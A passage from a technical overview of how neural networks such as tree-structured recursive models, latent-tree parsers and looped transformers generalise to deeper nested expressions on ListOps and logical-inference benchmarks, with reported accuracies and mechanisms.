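| Gated recursive cell | Left to right | Ray Chowdhury and Caragea | 93 | 88 | 81 |
| LSTM | Left to right | Shen | 84 | 78 | 69 |

The correct tree helps each kind of function, and it helps more on larger formulas. The choice of function also matters. At eight and ten connectives, the gated cell working from left to right did about as well as the TreeLSTM with the correct tree, though the figures come from different studies. The simplest function held up best, so the TreeLSTM's elaborate memory was no advantage here.

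### ListOps

The gap between tree models and sequence models was wider on ListOps. Nangia and Bowman trained a TreeLSTM and an LSTM on 90,000 expressions and tested them on 10,000 new ones. Given the correct trees, the TreeLSTM scored 98.7% with vectors of 128 numbers. The LSTM scored 73.3% with vectors of the same size and only 74.4% with vectors of 1,024 numbers. However, the test expressions were no deeper than those seen in training.

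Ray Chowdhury and Caragea trained a gated recursive cell with correct trees on 100,000 expressions nested at most six deep. It was 99.95% accurate on expressions nested eight to ten deep, with the same limits on length and arity as in training. In their 2024 study, an ordinary transformer scored 63% on this kind of test after training on ten times as much data.

The tree model was also right on 99.8% of expressions with 900 to 1,000 symbols and depths of up to 20. If its errors were independent and each one made the final answer wrong, that accuracy would imply only about two errors per million compositions. A recursive network can thus keep errors from accumulating much if it learns its function precisely enough.

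The same network did far worse with more arguments per operator. After training on lists of up to five arguments, its accuracy was about 77% on lists of 10 or 15. Greater length cannot be the main reason, since the network handled equally long expressions with shorter lists. Longer lists create unfamiliar compositions, unlike deeper nesting, which repeats familiar ones. MED probably contributes to the problem, because before the last of 15 arguments it can have received almost two million different collections of digits, compared with 1,001 for lists of five.

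Does the tree help because it groups the right parts, or because it adds computation steps? Ray Chowdhury and Caragea also ran the gated cell on wrong trees, using the original ListOps data and training on expressions of up to 100 symbols. Every version performs the same number of compositions on a given expression. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Tree | Original test set | 200–300 symbols | 900–1,000 symbols |
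|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 99.95 | 99.88 | 100 |
| Random | 70.56 | 48.70 | 37.53 |
| Balanced | 59.4 | 44.85 | 35.70 |
| Left-to-right chain | 84.05 | 33.85 | 15.1 |

The left-to-right chain performs all its compositions one after another, so it has at least as many sequential steps as any of the trees, yet it does worst on long expressions. So more steps are not enough for this kind of network; it also has to combine the right parts.

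An experiment in *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (Pert, Alrajeh and Russo, 2026) confirms that an incorrect tree helps little with depth. The networks were trained on a million ListOps expressions with depth up to 3, length up to 40 and up to 9 arguments per operator. One network used the gated cell in a balanced tree, which pairs neighbouring symbols regardless of their brackets. On test expressions with up to 14 arguments per operator, its accuracy was 79.1% when depth was at most 3 and 53.1% when depth could reach 5. The two test sets covered the same ranges of length. An LSTM's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 48.1%, so the balanced tree's lead shrank from 16.4 to 5.0 percentage points on the deeper set.

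### Networks that rearrange whole trees

A recursive network compresses each part of the input into one vector of fixed size. Soulos, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Differentiable Tree Operations Promote Compositional Generalization*, took a different approach. Their Differentiable Tree Machine receives a tree, keeps trees in a memory and produces another tree as output. It represents a tree as a sum

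T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

where each f is the vector of a symbol, each r is the vector of a position in the tree, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. The position vectors are at right angles to each other and have length 1, so multiplying T by a position vector recovers the symbol there exactly.

The machine has three built-in operations from the programming language Lisp. One extracts the left subtree, another the right subtree, and the third joins two trees under a new root. At each step, a transformer layer chooses trees from memory and assigns a weight to each operation. The machine then stores the weighted sum of the results as a new tree. During training it blends operations and trees, so small changes to the weights can gradually improve the output. By the end of training, it usually picks a single operation and a single tree at each step.

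Extracting a subtree moves every symbol in it up one level, regardless of the subtree's size. Soulos and colleagues tested the Differentiable Tree Machine on converting sentence trees into logical forms and back. The test trees had longer strings of adjectives than the training trees and had symbols in positions that were empty in training. The machine got every test item right, while an ordinary transformer and an LSTM, which received the trees as bracketed text, got none.

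A correct tree is not always enough. Two other networks had architectures designed to use the trees, but one, based on TreeLSTMs, scored 10%, and the other, a transformer that encoded tree positions, scored 3%.

The machine's success on new structures depends on its built-in operations for taking trees apart and putting them together. When Soulos and colleagues made it learn these three operations from data, its accuracy on new structures fell from 100% to 35%, while its accuracy on new words stayed at 99%.

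The original machine also needs a maximum tree depth to be set before training. A limit of 10 requires 2,047 position vectors, and a limit of 20 requires more than two million. *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations* (Soulos, Conklin and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that saves memory by storing only occupied positions. Each position has a number whose binary digits record the path from the root. To extract the left subtree, the machine keeps the even numbers and removes their last binary digit. The new version matched the original's perfect score on unseen structures with about 1 million parameters instead of 72 million.

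It can also start from plain text, treating each word as a tree with one node. On SCAN, a test of translating simple commands into sequences of actions, the best of five runs reached 75% accuracy on longer sequences than in training when Soulos and colleagues supplied correct trees for the output sequences. When they instead placed the output symbols in a uniform tree that ignored their structure, accuracy was 6%, about the same as an ordinary transformer's 7%.

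On GeoQuery, a small set of English questions paired with database queries, the new machine scored 20% on longer items, compared with 26% for a transformer. On questions similar to those in training, the machine scored 73% and the transformer 88%. With only about 500 training examples, the machine could not use its built-in operations well enough to beat the transformer.

### Why success with a tree does not make the tree necessary

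On ListOps, a network with the correct tree and a suitable function can handle much deeper recursion than it was trained on, as long as the lists are no longer than in training. This does not mean that a network needs the tree. The poor results of the LSTM and of the networks given wrong trees show only that those designs fail under those training conditions. Another design might succeed without representing a tree. The LSTM that Bowman and colleagues tested in 2015 generalised to larger formulas without one.

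Supplying the tree also removes part of the problem, because the recursive network is given the correct structure of the test expressions even when they are deeper than those in training. In ListOps, a simple program can get this structure from the brackets. English sentences have no brackets, so a parser has to work out the tree first, and it may fail on sentences nested more deeply than those it was trained on.

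## Can a network find the tree for itself and still go deeper?

Without a supplied tree, a recursive network has to learn which parts to combine as well as how to combine them, and its only feedback is whether the final answer was right. In 2018, Nangia and Bowman tested two early models that learn their own trees, RL-SPINN and the Gumbel-tree model, on ListOps. Both combined vectors with a TreeLSTM. Their best runs scored 64.8% and 61.0%, below the 74.4% of an ordinary LSTM, although a TreeLSTM given the correct trees scored 98.7%.

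The same two models had done well on an English test of whether one sentence follows from another. RL-SPINN scored 83.3% and the Gumbel-tree model 84.6%, while a TreeLSTM that used trees from a conventional parser scored 80.9%. Evidently a model can do well on such a test without good trees.

Nangia and Bowman trained each model four times from different random starting weights and compared the resulting trees using the F1 score, which is 100 if two trees group the symbols identically. The score between runs was 30.8 for RL-SPINN and 32.3 for the Gumbel-tree model, hardly more than the 30.1 for random trees. Nangia and Bowman suspect that the models kept changing their parsing strategy, so the composition function never had stable inputs to learn from. The best RL-SPINN run scored 71.1 against the correct trees but still did worse than the LSTM on the task.

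### Why it is hard to learn what to combine

The expression [MAX 2 [MIN 8 5] [SM 7 [MED 1 4 6]]] has 15 symbols, which allow 2,674,440 different binary trees. The Gumbel-tree model builds one of them greedily, always merging the two neighbouring vectors whose candidate parent gets the highest score.

Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would change the error. Picking the highest score gives no useful gradient. If "[MAX 2" scores 1.3 and "2 [MIN" scores 1.1, raising the second score to 1.2 changes neither the tree nor the answer, but raising it past 1.3 changes the tree abruptly.

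The Gumbel-tree model uses a substitute gradient. It computes the answer from the winning candidate, but computes the gradient as if it had used a weighted average of all candidates. RL-SPINN uses reinforcement learning. It reads symbols onto a stack, and each action either adds the next symbol or combines the top two entries. The worked expression takes 29 actions, which all share a single reward at the end, so a sensible action in a bad sequence gets a low reward. Chowdhury and Caragea (2021), in *Modeling Hierarchical Structures with Continuous Recursive Neural Networks*, describe both methods as flawed because substitute gradients are systematically wrong and reinforcement learning is noisy.

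A greedy model also can't undo a merge, so once it has combined 2 with "[MIN", it can't build the correct tree for that expression.

More careful training was enough to get good results on inputs like those seen in training. Havrylov and colleagues (2019) used a parser similar to that of the Gumbel-tree model, but trained it with reinforcement learning and kept its training separate from that of the composition function. *Ordered Memory Baselines* (2023) lists the additions that took their model from 66.2% to 99.2% on ListOps. One compared the reward for each sampled tree with the reward for the tree the parser currently scored highest, which reduces noise. Another limited how far the parser could change in one update, and a third encouraged it to keep trying different trees. The architecture could therefore represent a good solution, and the poor results of 2018 came from how it was trained.

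Three later designs avoid reinforcement learning altogether, because ordinary gradients can pass through their choices.

### Ordered Memory

*Ordered Memory* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2019) gave a recurrent network a stack with a fixed number of slots. Each occupied slot holds one vector representing a stretch of the input the network has already combined. Older stretches are further down the stack.

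Suppose the network has just read "[MAX 2 [MIN 8 5]" and the next symbol is "[SM". Ideally, the stack holds "[MAX 2" in one slot and "[MIN 8 5" in the slot above it. The network has also prepared a list of candidates, the parts of the tree that may now be complete: the closing bracket alone, "[MIN 8 5]", and "[MAX 2 [MIN 8 5]". It then does the following:

1. It compares "[SM" with each candidate and distributes attention weights that add up to 1. Here all the weight should go to "[MAX 2 [MIN 8 5]", because the SM list is the next argument of MAX.
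2. It stores this candidate in the slot that held "[MAX 2" and drops everything above. Slots further down keep their contents.
3. It combines "[SM" with the stored vector, then the result with the next slot down, and so on. The results are the candidates for the next symbol, and the last of them represents everything read so far.

In the formula for the second step, slot 1 is the top of the stack, *p*ⱼ is the attention weight on slot *j*, and Cᵢ is the candidate for slot *i*:

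Mᵢ ← (1 − wᵢ)Mᵢ + wᵢCᵢ, where wᵢ = pᵢ + pᵢ₊₁ + pᵢ₊₂ + …

If all the weight is on slot 4, w is 1 for slots 1 to 4 and 0 for the slots below, which stay unchanged. When attention is divided, some slots hold a blend of old and new contents. The blend changes smoothly with the weights, so training can adjust the weights. Earlier differentiable stacks averaged two versions of the whole stack, one from before an item was removed and one from after. This blurred every slot at once, and the blur built up from step to step.

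After training on logical formulas with at most six connectives, Ordered Memory was 98% accurate at seven connectives and 92% at twelve. This matched the same gated recursive cell when it was given the correct trees, while an LSTM fell from 88% to 69%. When Shen and colleagues replaced the gated cell in Ordered Memory with the simple tanh function, accuracy dropped to 69% at seven connectives and 53% at twelve, even though the tanh function had held up best when the correct trees came with the input. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea offer a plausible reason in their work on Beam Tree Cells: a powerful enough composition function can compensate for local errors in the tree.

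Ordered Memory needs a slot for each part waiting to be combined, so the number of slots limits the depth it can handle.

### Continuous Recursive Neural Networks

The Continuous Recursive Neural Network, or CRvNN, which Chowdhury and Caragea introduced in 2021, has no stack. Every symbol keeps its position, and the network gradually removes the positions it no longer needs. Position *i* has a vector rᵢ and an existence probability eᵢ, which starts at 1. At each step, a small network looks at the position and its neighbours and computes cᵢ, the probability that position *i* should hand its contents to the right. The updates are

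rᵢ ← Lᵢ · f(ℓᵢ, rᵢ) + (1 − Lᵢ) · rᵢ

eᵢ ← eᵢ(1 − cᵢ)

Here *f* is the gated recursive cell, ℓᵢ is the vector of the nearest surviving neighbour on the left, and Lᵢ is that neighbour's value of *c*. If *c* is 1 for "[MIN" and 0 for the 8 that follows it, the position of the 8 receives a vector for "[MIN 8", and the position of "[MIN" disappears.

With probabilities between 0 and 1, it is no longer clear which neighbour is the nearest survivor. CRvNN therefore takes a weighted average of all positions to the left. The weight of position *j* is the probability that *j* still exists and everything between *j* and *i* is gone:

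eⱼ × (1 − eⱼ₊₁) × … × (1 − eᵢ₋₁)

If the position directly to the left has an existence probability of 0.1 and the one before it has a probability of 1, their weights are 0.1 and 0.9. The main experiments in the 2021 paper used a closely related formula that did slightly better.

Two neighbours must not hand over their contents at the same time. If "[MIN" moved into the position of the 8 while the 8 moved on to the 5, the operator would end up in a position that was about to vanish. CRvNN prevents this by making neighbours compete. From a raw score uᵢ for each position, it computes

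cᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / (exp(uᵢ) + exp(u of left neighbour) + exp(u of right neighbour) + 1)

so a high score on one side lowers the probability on the other. Without this competition, average accuracy on ListOps fell from 99.6% to 90.8% and varied widely between runs.

Positions that are not neighbours can pass on their contents at the same time. In the worked expression, the first step can produce "[MAX 2", "[MIN 8", "[SM 7" and "[MED 1" together. In the second step, "[MIN 8" combines with the 5 and "[MED 1" combines with the 4, while the other two stay unchanged. The 14 compositions take eight steps in total. The network stops when every position except the last has an existence probability close to 0, so deeper expressions automatically get more steps.

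When the probabilities are fractional, CRvNN follows a blend of several trees, and Chowdhury and Caragea must round the probabilities to get a single tree. The design still forces the network to merge neighbouring vectors until one remains, so it counts as building an explicit tree. After training on ListOps expressions of at most 100 symbols, CRvNN averaged 96.8% accuracy on expressions of 900 to 1,000 symbols.

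### Beam Tree Cells

Ray Chowdhury and Caragea's Beam Tree Cell returns to the Gumbel-tree procedure of scoring neighbouring pairs, but keeps several partial trees, usually five. For each partial tree, it computes all possible merges, turns their scores into probabilities and tries the five most probable. This gives up to 25 new partial trees. Each new tree's probability is the product of the probabilities of its merges so far, and the cell keeps the five most probable trees.

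Suppose the network keeps only two trees, A and B. The first merge has probability 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B, so a greedy model would discard B. The next merge has probability 0.3 in A and 0.9 in B. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.18 for A and 0.36 for B, so B now ranks higher.

At the end, the network averages the root vectors of the surviving trees, weighted by their probabilities. If A and B are complete, their weights are one third and two thirds. Because these weights change smoothly with the scores, the network can learn the scores by ordinary gradient descent, without a substitute gradient. If B's root vector leads to the right answer and A's does not, training will raise the scores of the merges in B.

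However, discarded trees contribute nothing to the gradient. A variant called OneSoft keeps the four best trees unchanged and blends the rest into a fifth, so training can still improve the score of a tree that would otherwise have been discarded.

Ray Chowdhury and Caragea trained these models on original ListOps expressions with at most 100 symbols. On expressions of 900 to 1,000 symbols, the greedy Gumbel-tree model with a gated cell scored 37.9%, the Beam Tree Cell 86.7%, and the OneSoft variant 97.2%. When the researchers ran the Gumbel-tree model five times on each expression and averaged the root vectors, accuracy was only 25.1%, so having five trees does not by itself explain the improvement. The trees in a Beam Tree Cell compete for a place throughout the process, which the researchers think helps the network find good ones.

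### What the search costs

Finding the tree takes much more time and memory than reading from left to right. The table shows what it took to train each model on 100 expressions of 900 to 1,000 symbols, as Chowdhury and Caragea measured it for a later paper, *Recursion in Recursion* (2023):

| Model | Minutes | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Gated cell, left to right | 1.3 | 0.03 |
| Ordered Memory | 38.2 | 0.35 |
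| CRvNN, without early stopping | 8.0 | 42.79 |
| Beam Tree Cell | 5.1 | 27.27 |
| Efficient Beam Tree | 5.5 | 2.78 |
| Two-level Beam Tree | 0.3 | 0.23 |

Ordered Memory is slow because it works down its whole stack for every symbol. CRvNN needs a table of weights between all pairs of positions. A third design blends all possible trees instead of choosing one, and it used 32 GB of memory for expressions of just 200 to 250 symbols.

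The original Beam Tree Cell must compose every neighbouring pair before it can score the merge. The efficient version, from *Efficient Beam Tree Recursion* (Chowdhury and Caragea, 2023), scores each pair directly from the first 64 numbers of each vector and composes only the pairs it selects. The reasoning is that parsing depends on whether a symbol is a digit, not on which digit it is.

The two-level version cuts the input into chunks of about 30 vectors during training, reduces each chunk to one vector with an Efficient Beam Tree, and repeats the process on the results. It scored 97.1% on expressions of 900 to 1,000 symbols, but for this test Chowdhury and Caragea generally removed the chunks and let the network search the whole expression. The efficiency gains therefore apply mainly to training.

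### Tests on deeper lists

Ray Chowdhury and Caragea call their test of greater depth at unchanged length and arity ListOps-DG. Its 100,000 training expressions have depth at most 6, and its 2,000 test expressions have depth 8 to 10. Another 2,000 expressions, of depth 7, serve for choosing settings. ListOps-DG2 has the same limits but a million training expressions. The table shows accuracy in percent, with results for the longer expressions and longer lists alongside:

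| Model | Training set | Depth 8–10 | 900–1,000 symbols | 10 arguments | 15 arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated cell, correct tree | 100,000 | 99.95 | 99.8 | 76.95 | 77.1 |
| Ordered Memory | 100,000 | 99.95 | 96.4 | 79.95 | 77.55 |
| CRvNN | 100,000 | 99.9 | 98.9 | 65.7 | 43.4 |
| Beam Tree Cell | 100,000 | 99.95 | 99.9 | 75.35 | 72.05 |
| CRvNN | 1,000,000 | 100 | 99.4 | 67.1 | 46.05 |
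| Transformer | 1,000,000 | 63.24 | 10.1 | 19.2 | 15.75 |

All three models that find their own trees handled depths 8 to 10 as well as the network with the correct trees. Training data can't explain the large gap between these models and the transformer, since CRvNN reached 99.9% with a tenth as much data.

The figures are medians of three runs, which hide a weakness of Ordered Memory. In ten runs, it averaged 99.94% at depths 8 to 10, but only 61.85% on expressions of 900 to 1,000 symbols, with a standard deviation of 29 points. The Beam Tree Cell averaged 97.85% on the long expressions, with a standard deviation of about 4 points. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea think that small errors build up in Ordered Memory because it updates its blended slots for every symbol. A network can therefore handle a few more levels of depth in every run and still fail on much longer inputs in some runs.

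On logical inference, Ray Chowdhury and Caragea compared CRvNN with a transformer after training on formulas with at most six connectives. Accuracy in percent was:

| Connectives | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRvNN | 97.8 | 97.1 | 96.1 | 94.6 | 94.4 | 92.2 |
| Transformer | 90.7 | 82.3 | 73.3 | 67.5 | 57.4 | 52.3 |

CRvNN's decline resembles that of networks with the correct trees, so most of its errors probably come from composing unfamiliar formulas, not from finding the wrong tree.

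The brackets in both tasks make the tree easier to find than it would be in English. A network that has learned what brackets mean can apply the same rule at any depth. But it has to see enough nesting to learn the rule, and CRvNN breaks down when its training examples go no deeper than depth 2.

### Why longer lists cause trouble

Like the network with the correct trees, the networks that find their own trees did much worse on lists of 10 or 15 arguments than on deeper nesting. With 15 arguments, CRvNN scored 46%, while the Neural Data Router, which builds no tree, scored 56%.

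On expressions with long lists, the network with the correct trees is wrong almost a quarter of the time, and these errors can only come from how it composes the parts. Ordered Memory did about as well as this network, or slightly better, so wrong trees are unlikely to be its main problem either.

Bad trees did lower the Beam Tree Cell's accuracy. After training on the original ListOps data, it scored 63.7% on lists with 15 arguments, while the Efficient Beam Tree scored 79%, the same as the network with the correct trees. The two versions differ mainly in how they score possible merges. The Beam Tree Cell's scoring depends on a composed vector, which may look unfamiliar in a long list. Without that dependence, having to find the tree no longer seems to reduce accuracy. CRvNN's much lower score suggests that it often merges the wrong parts of long lists, and ten times as much training data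 raised its score by less than three points.

The errors show that none of these networks learned all four operations in general form. They learned enough to handle lists of up to five arguments, and greater depth requires no more than that. Near-perfect accuracy at depth 10 therefore shows that a network can reuse what it has learned at every level, not that it has learned the operations in general form.

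### Does it have to be the right tree?

A network can succeed with a tree that differs from the reference tree. On logical inference, the trees that Shen and colleagues extracted from Ordered Memory had an average F1 score of 84.3 against the reference trees, with a standard deviation of 14.4 between runs. Accuracy varied by only about one point. In a 2022 thesis, Shen compared trees from different runs and noted that all of them were valid ways to compute the right result. For example, a network processing *(p1 and p2)* can start by combining either *p1* with "and" or "and" with *p2*.

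A tree that ignores the brackets can still give the right answer. Nangia and Bowman show an expression for which RL-SPINN first combined three nested operators that the correct tree would keep apart. All three were SM, which adds digits, so the grouping didn't change the result.

The choice of tree hardly seems to matter on ordinary English. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea tested models on MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy was 72.2% with random trees, 71.6% with the Beam Tree Cell and 72.2% with CRvNN. This fits the 2018 finding that latent-tree models could do well on such a test but fail on ListOps.

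On ListOps, by contrast, random and balanced trees did badly even near the training lengths, as the comparison of correct and wrong trees showed. Balanced trees also did poorly on logical inference, where their accuracy in Chowdhury and Caragea's tests fell from 78% at eight connectives to 58% at twelve, below that of an ordinary LSTM.

Balanced trees are nevertheless attractive because they are fast. A network that combines neighbours in pairs needs only ten rounds for 1,000 symbols, and it doesn't have to search for anything. Pert and colleagues (2026) tried to make them more reliable with a Log-Depth Recurrent Unit, which combines two vectors *a* and *b* like this, leaving out constant terms:

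W(V₁(g₁ ⊙ a) + V₂(g₂ ⊙ b))

W, V₁ and V₂ are learned matrices, and a small network computes the gates g₁ and g₂ from *a* and *b*. Addition is associative, meaning that (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c), and the matrices initially leave their inputs unchanged. This encourages the whole operation to be roughly associative. If it were exactly associative, every tree would give the same result, so the balanced tree would be as good as any other.

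The approach works well on regular languages, which need only a fixed, finite memory. After training on strings of up to 40 symbols, the unit was 100% accurate on strings of 41 to 500 symbols in 18 of 21 tasks. It scored 96% on one of the other three, which was to check brackets of a single type nested at most twelve deep. Accuracy rose to at least 99.9% when the training strings had up to 100 symbols. Pert and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that short strings rarely contain some of the combinations that long strings require.

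The unit did less well on ListOps. After training at depths up to 3, it scored 45.9% on test expressions with depth up to 5 and at most nine arguments per operator. An LSTM, which reads from left to right, scored 44.9%, and a balanced tree with the gated recursive cell scored 49.6%. Without information about the brackets, the unit and the balanced tree did only slightly better than the LSTM.

The worked expression shows why depth is a problem for them. After two rounds, a balanced tree has combined the symbols into these four fragments:

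`[MAX 2 [MIN 8` · `5 ] [SM 7` · `[MED 1 4 6` · `] ] ]`

The first fragment contains two unfinished lists, and the second finishes a list that began elsewhere and starts another. A vector for such a fragment has to record every open operator and its running value. An open list under MAX, MIN or SM has 30 possible states, because each of the three operators can have ten running values. Three open lists have 27,000 possible combinations and five have 24.3 million, so training at depth 3 covers very little of what can occur at depth 5.

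With the correct tree, no vector has to describe more than one unfinished list, whatever the depth. A latent tree can differ from the correct one and keep this advantage, as long as it doesn't mix symbols from inside a list with symbols from outside it before the list is finished.

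## Can a transformer without a tree go deeper by repeating one layer?

In a standard transformer, every layer has its own weights, so an operation that the third layer has learned is not available in the ninth. A looped transformer applies the same layer, or the same small block of layers, again and again. If h(r) stands for the vectors of all the symbols after *r* passes and *f* for the block, then

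h(r + 1) = f(h(r))

Every pass, or loop, uses the same weights, so a network trained with eight loops can run sixteen on a harder input. This suits nested expressions, because a deeper expression needs more rounds of computation but no new operations. If one loop evaluates every list whose arguments are known, an expression of depth 3 takes three loops and one of depth 30 takes thirty.

The design doesn't guarantee that a loop will do this, though. Training usually checks only the answer after the last loop, and many different functions *f* can give the right answer then. Some of them give wrong answers as soon as the network runs for more loops.

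Looping may also change what a network learns at the depths it is trained on. In *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones*, Gong, Liu and Teng (2025) trained two toy networks to predict the last symbol of short random sequences. One applied an attention layer once, and the other applied it three times. Both soon mastered the easy sequences, but only the looped network kept improving on the hard ones, from about 45% to 55%. Gong and colleagues conjecture that this difference comes from the shape of the error surface that training descends.

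### Repetition on its own

Answering "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" takes two steps, or hops, first from the song to John Lennon and then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues built an artificial version of this task with 200 entities and 10 relations in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026). The network memorizes the individual facts. It then receives a starting entity and a series of relations, and has to name the final entity without writing down the ones in between. A standard transformer has trouble with such questions because it may have stored a fact in an early layer, where later layers can't use it. In a looped transformer, every fact is available in every loop.

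The looped network repeated a block of four layers. When trained with six loops on questions of up to 12 hops, it could answer questions of up to 14 hops. When trained with eight loops, it reached 19 hops. Both results required more loops at test time than in training. A network trained with a number of loops that varied randomly between two and eight also reached 19 hops.

Finding a rule that works in every loop seems to be the hard part. In a run that gradually added longer questions, the network needed over 1.3 million training steps to master four-hop questions, then very few more to learn questions of up to 19 hops.

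However, running more loops eventually did harm. Kohli and colleagues measured the correct entity's lead in score over its closest competitor. This lead grew with each loop up to a peak and then shrank, a decline researchers call overthinking. The peak was lower for longer questions, so they had a smaller lead to lose.

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, looked inside two looped transformers to find out why they break down. They trained both on chains of up to 11 operations and tested them on longer ones. One network receives the input again at every loop. It keeps the current entity at the position where the answer will appear, and its attention moves one relation to the right per loop. The other network, which follows the design of Kohli and colleagues, receives the input only once. Its intermediate results move along the sequence, so the entity reached after the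 fifth relation appears at that relation's position. Each network kept using its own method for a few operations beyond its training.

In the network that reads the input once, an entity became almost unusable within a few loops of being computed. Liang and colleagues could still read it off its vector with 96.9% accuracy, but the network's score for the correct next entity fell from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding one fixed vector, which marks the difference between fresh and old results, raised the score to 0.698. A looped network therefore has to preserve each intermediate result in a form that the next loop can use.

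Long inputs damaged the stored entity in the network that receives the input repeatedly. On inputs of 30 symbols, the network got only 5.5% of the transitions from the 12th to the 19th right. Accuracy rose to 83.6% when the researchers replaced the stored vector with the one from a 20-symbol version of the same input, so the rest of the long input was evidently still usable.

Neither network recovered well from its mistakes, so errors accumulate along a chain as they do over the compositions in a tree. If later steps are also less reliable than earlier ones, accuracy falls faster than it would at a constant error rate.

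A network can also reach the right answer without following every step. Suppose the task is to multiply a running value by a series of numbers modulo 50, adding 1 each time. Multiplying 3, 8 or 13 by 10 gives the same result modulo 50, so a network that confuses these values before that step can still get the right answer. On tasks with such shortcuts, both networks sometimes handled longer chains even though Liang and colleagues could not find the early intermediate values in the networks. ListOps has the same kind of shortcut, because the maximum of a list that contains a 9 is 9 whatever the other values are.

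### Why extra loops help only up to a point

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* that, for one simple task, there can be both a minimum and a maximum useful number of loops. The network receives a graph, which is a set of points with links between some of them, and has to determine whether a path connects each pair of points. In one experiment, they trained a network with three loops on eight separate paths of four points each. With six loops, it correctly identified every connection in two paths of 16 points. With too few loops it missed connections, and with too many it reported connections that did not exist.

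The proof covers a simplified transformer whose attention has no softmax, the function that normally turns match scores into weights. Its state is a table *H* with a row and a column for every point. Let *P* be a table that passes information from each point to its direct neighbours, and let *E* be a table in which all entries are equal, as if every point were connected to every other. After *t* loops, the state is

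H = E + γ^((3^t − 1)/2) × (P^(3^t) − E)

Each loop triples the distance that information has travelled, so three loops cover 27 steps and six cover 729. The network learns the number γ. When γ = 1, the state after t loops is exactly P^(3^t), and more loops can only help.

But training tends to produce a γ slightly below 1, because shrinking the second term lowers the network's error a little if information has not spread completely by the last training loop. The shrinkage is harmless at the training depth, but it grows rapidly with further loops. If the factor in front of the bracket is 0.99 after three loops, it is about 0.75 after six, 0.08 after eight and less than 0.001 after nine. By then, *H* is almost the same as *E*, and all points look connected.

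The minimum number of loops depends on how far information must travel in the test graph, while the maximum depends on the error the network learned in training. Training with more loops brings γ closer to 1, which raises the maximum. Yang and colleagues also show that, for graphs up to a certain difficulty, the training data alone is enough to choose a safe number of test loops.

All three 2026 studies use chains or graphs, not nested expressions. A chain has one running value, and the next operation is always the next symbol, so the network never has to store a 2 while it works out the median of another list. An ordinary recurrent network can do well on such a task if the symbols come in the right order. Csordás and colleagues gave an LSTM a symbol followed by a series of functions to apply to it. After training on chains of at most five functions, it was 100% accurate on chains of nine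 or ten. When they wrote the same chains backwards, it scored 22%. The 2026 studies therefore show that a loop can repeat a learned step beyond its training depth, but not that it can find where to apply that step in a nested expression.

Repetition alone has had mixed results on nested expressions. The network in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* was trained on Boolean expressions up to depth 8 and stayed above 90% accuracy up to depth 14, but other looped transformers have done much worse.

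### Gates and the nearest match

The Neural Data Router of Csordás and colleagues is a looped transformer with two added constraints, its gate and its nearest-match attention.

In each loop, the vector *h* of a position first collects information from other positions by attention, which gives a new vector *a*. From *a*, one small network computes a possible new value *u*, and another computes the gate *g*:

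g = σ(network(a))

new h = g ⊙ u + (1 − g) ⊙ h

As before, σ gives values between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies element by element. The old vector passes through unchanged if *g* is 0 and is replaced by the new value if *g* is 1. In [MAX 2 [MIN 8 5] [SM 7 [MED 1 4 6]]], the gate at MAX should stay closed until the values of MIN and SM are available. The gate depends on *a*, so it can take the rest of the expression into account. Training starts with the gates almost closed, at about 0.05, so the network has to learn when to open them.

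Ordinary attention has a fixed total weight to divide among all positions. If five closing brackets match equally well, each gets a fifth. Geometric attention instead gives each pair of positions its own match probability Pᵢⱼ between 0 and 1. The weight that position *i* gives to position *j* is

Aᵢⱼ = Pᵢⱼ × the product of (1 − Pᵢₖ) over all positions *k* closer to *i* than *j* is

If the nearest candidate matches with probability 0.9, it gets a weight of 0.9. An equally good match further away gets 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and a third match gets 0.009. The network can also learn to attend only to the left or only to the right. It doesn't need exact positions or distances, so longer inputs don't introduce position numbers that were absent from training.

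Csordás and colleagues tested the constraints separately and together. The table shows accuracy in percent on inputs beyond the training limit. "Lookup" is the task with chains of functions, where guessing scores about 13%, and the other two tests have depths of 7 and 8 after training up to depth 5:

| Model | Lookup, in order | Lookup, backwards | Arithmetic | ListOps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100 | 22 | 74 | 71 |
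| Looped transformer | 13 | 12 | 47 | 74 |
| With relative positions | 23 | 13 | 77 | 79 |
| With relative positions and gate | 99 | 19 | – | – |
| With geometric attention, no gate | 16 | 15 | – | – |
| With gate and a choice of position codes | 98 | 98 | 80 | 90 |
| Neural Data Router | 100 | 100 | 98 | 99 |

"Relative positions" means attention uses the distance between two symbols instead of their places in the input. In the second-to-last row, the network can use either distance or place at each position.

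On the lookup task, repetition alone did no better than guessing, and geometric attention without the gate did about the same. Adding the gate improved results the most, while geometric attention made the network reliable on all the tasks. The comparison isn't perfect, because the networks without a gate had fewer layers. Csordás and colleagues could not train larger ones successfully, even on inputs of depths seen in training.

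In this design, more loops make the router more accurate on long chains. On chains of nine or ten functions, it was at least 99% accurate with 12 loops, 62% to 75% accurate with 10, and at most 24% accurate with 8. Even with 8 loops, it got all new chains of up to five functions right. Extra steps are useful once the network has learned to do one operation at a time, whereas in the GPT-2 experiments, doubling the number of layers hardly changed the results on deep expressions.

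Csordás and colleagues could partly follow the computation on ListOps. One expression had a MAX list inside a MIN list inside a MED list, and elsewhere a second MED list with only digits. The network immediately identified the MAX list and the second MED list as ready and evaluated them in parallel. It treated MIN as ready only after the result of MAX had arrived. Each operation took about two loops, one to connect the arguments with their operator and one to write the result.

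### How far the router gets

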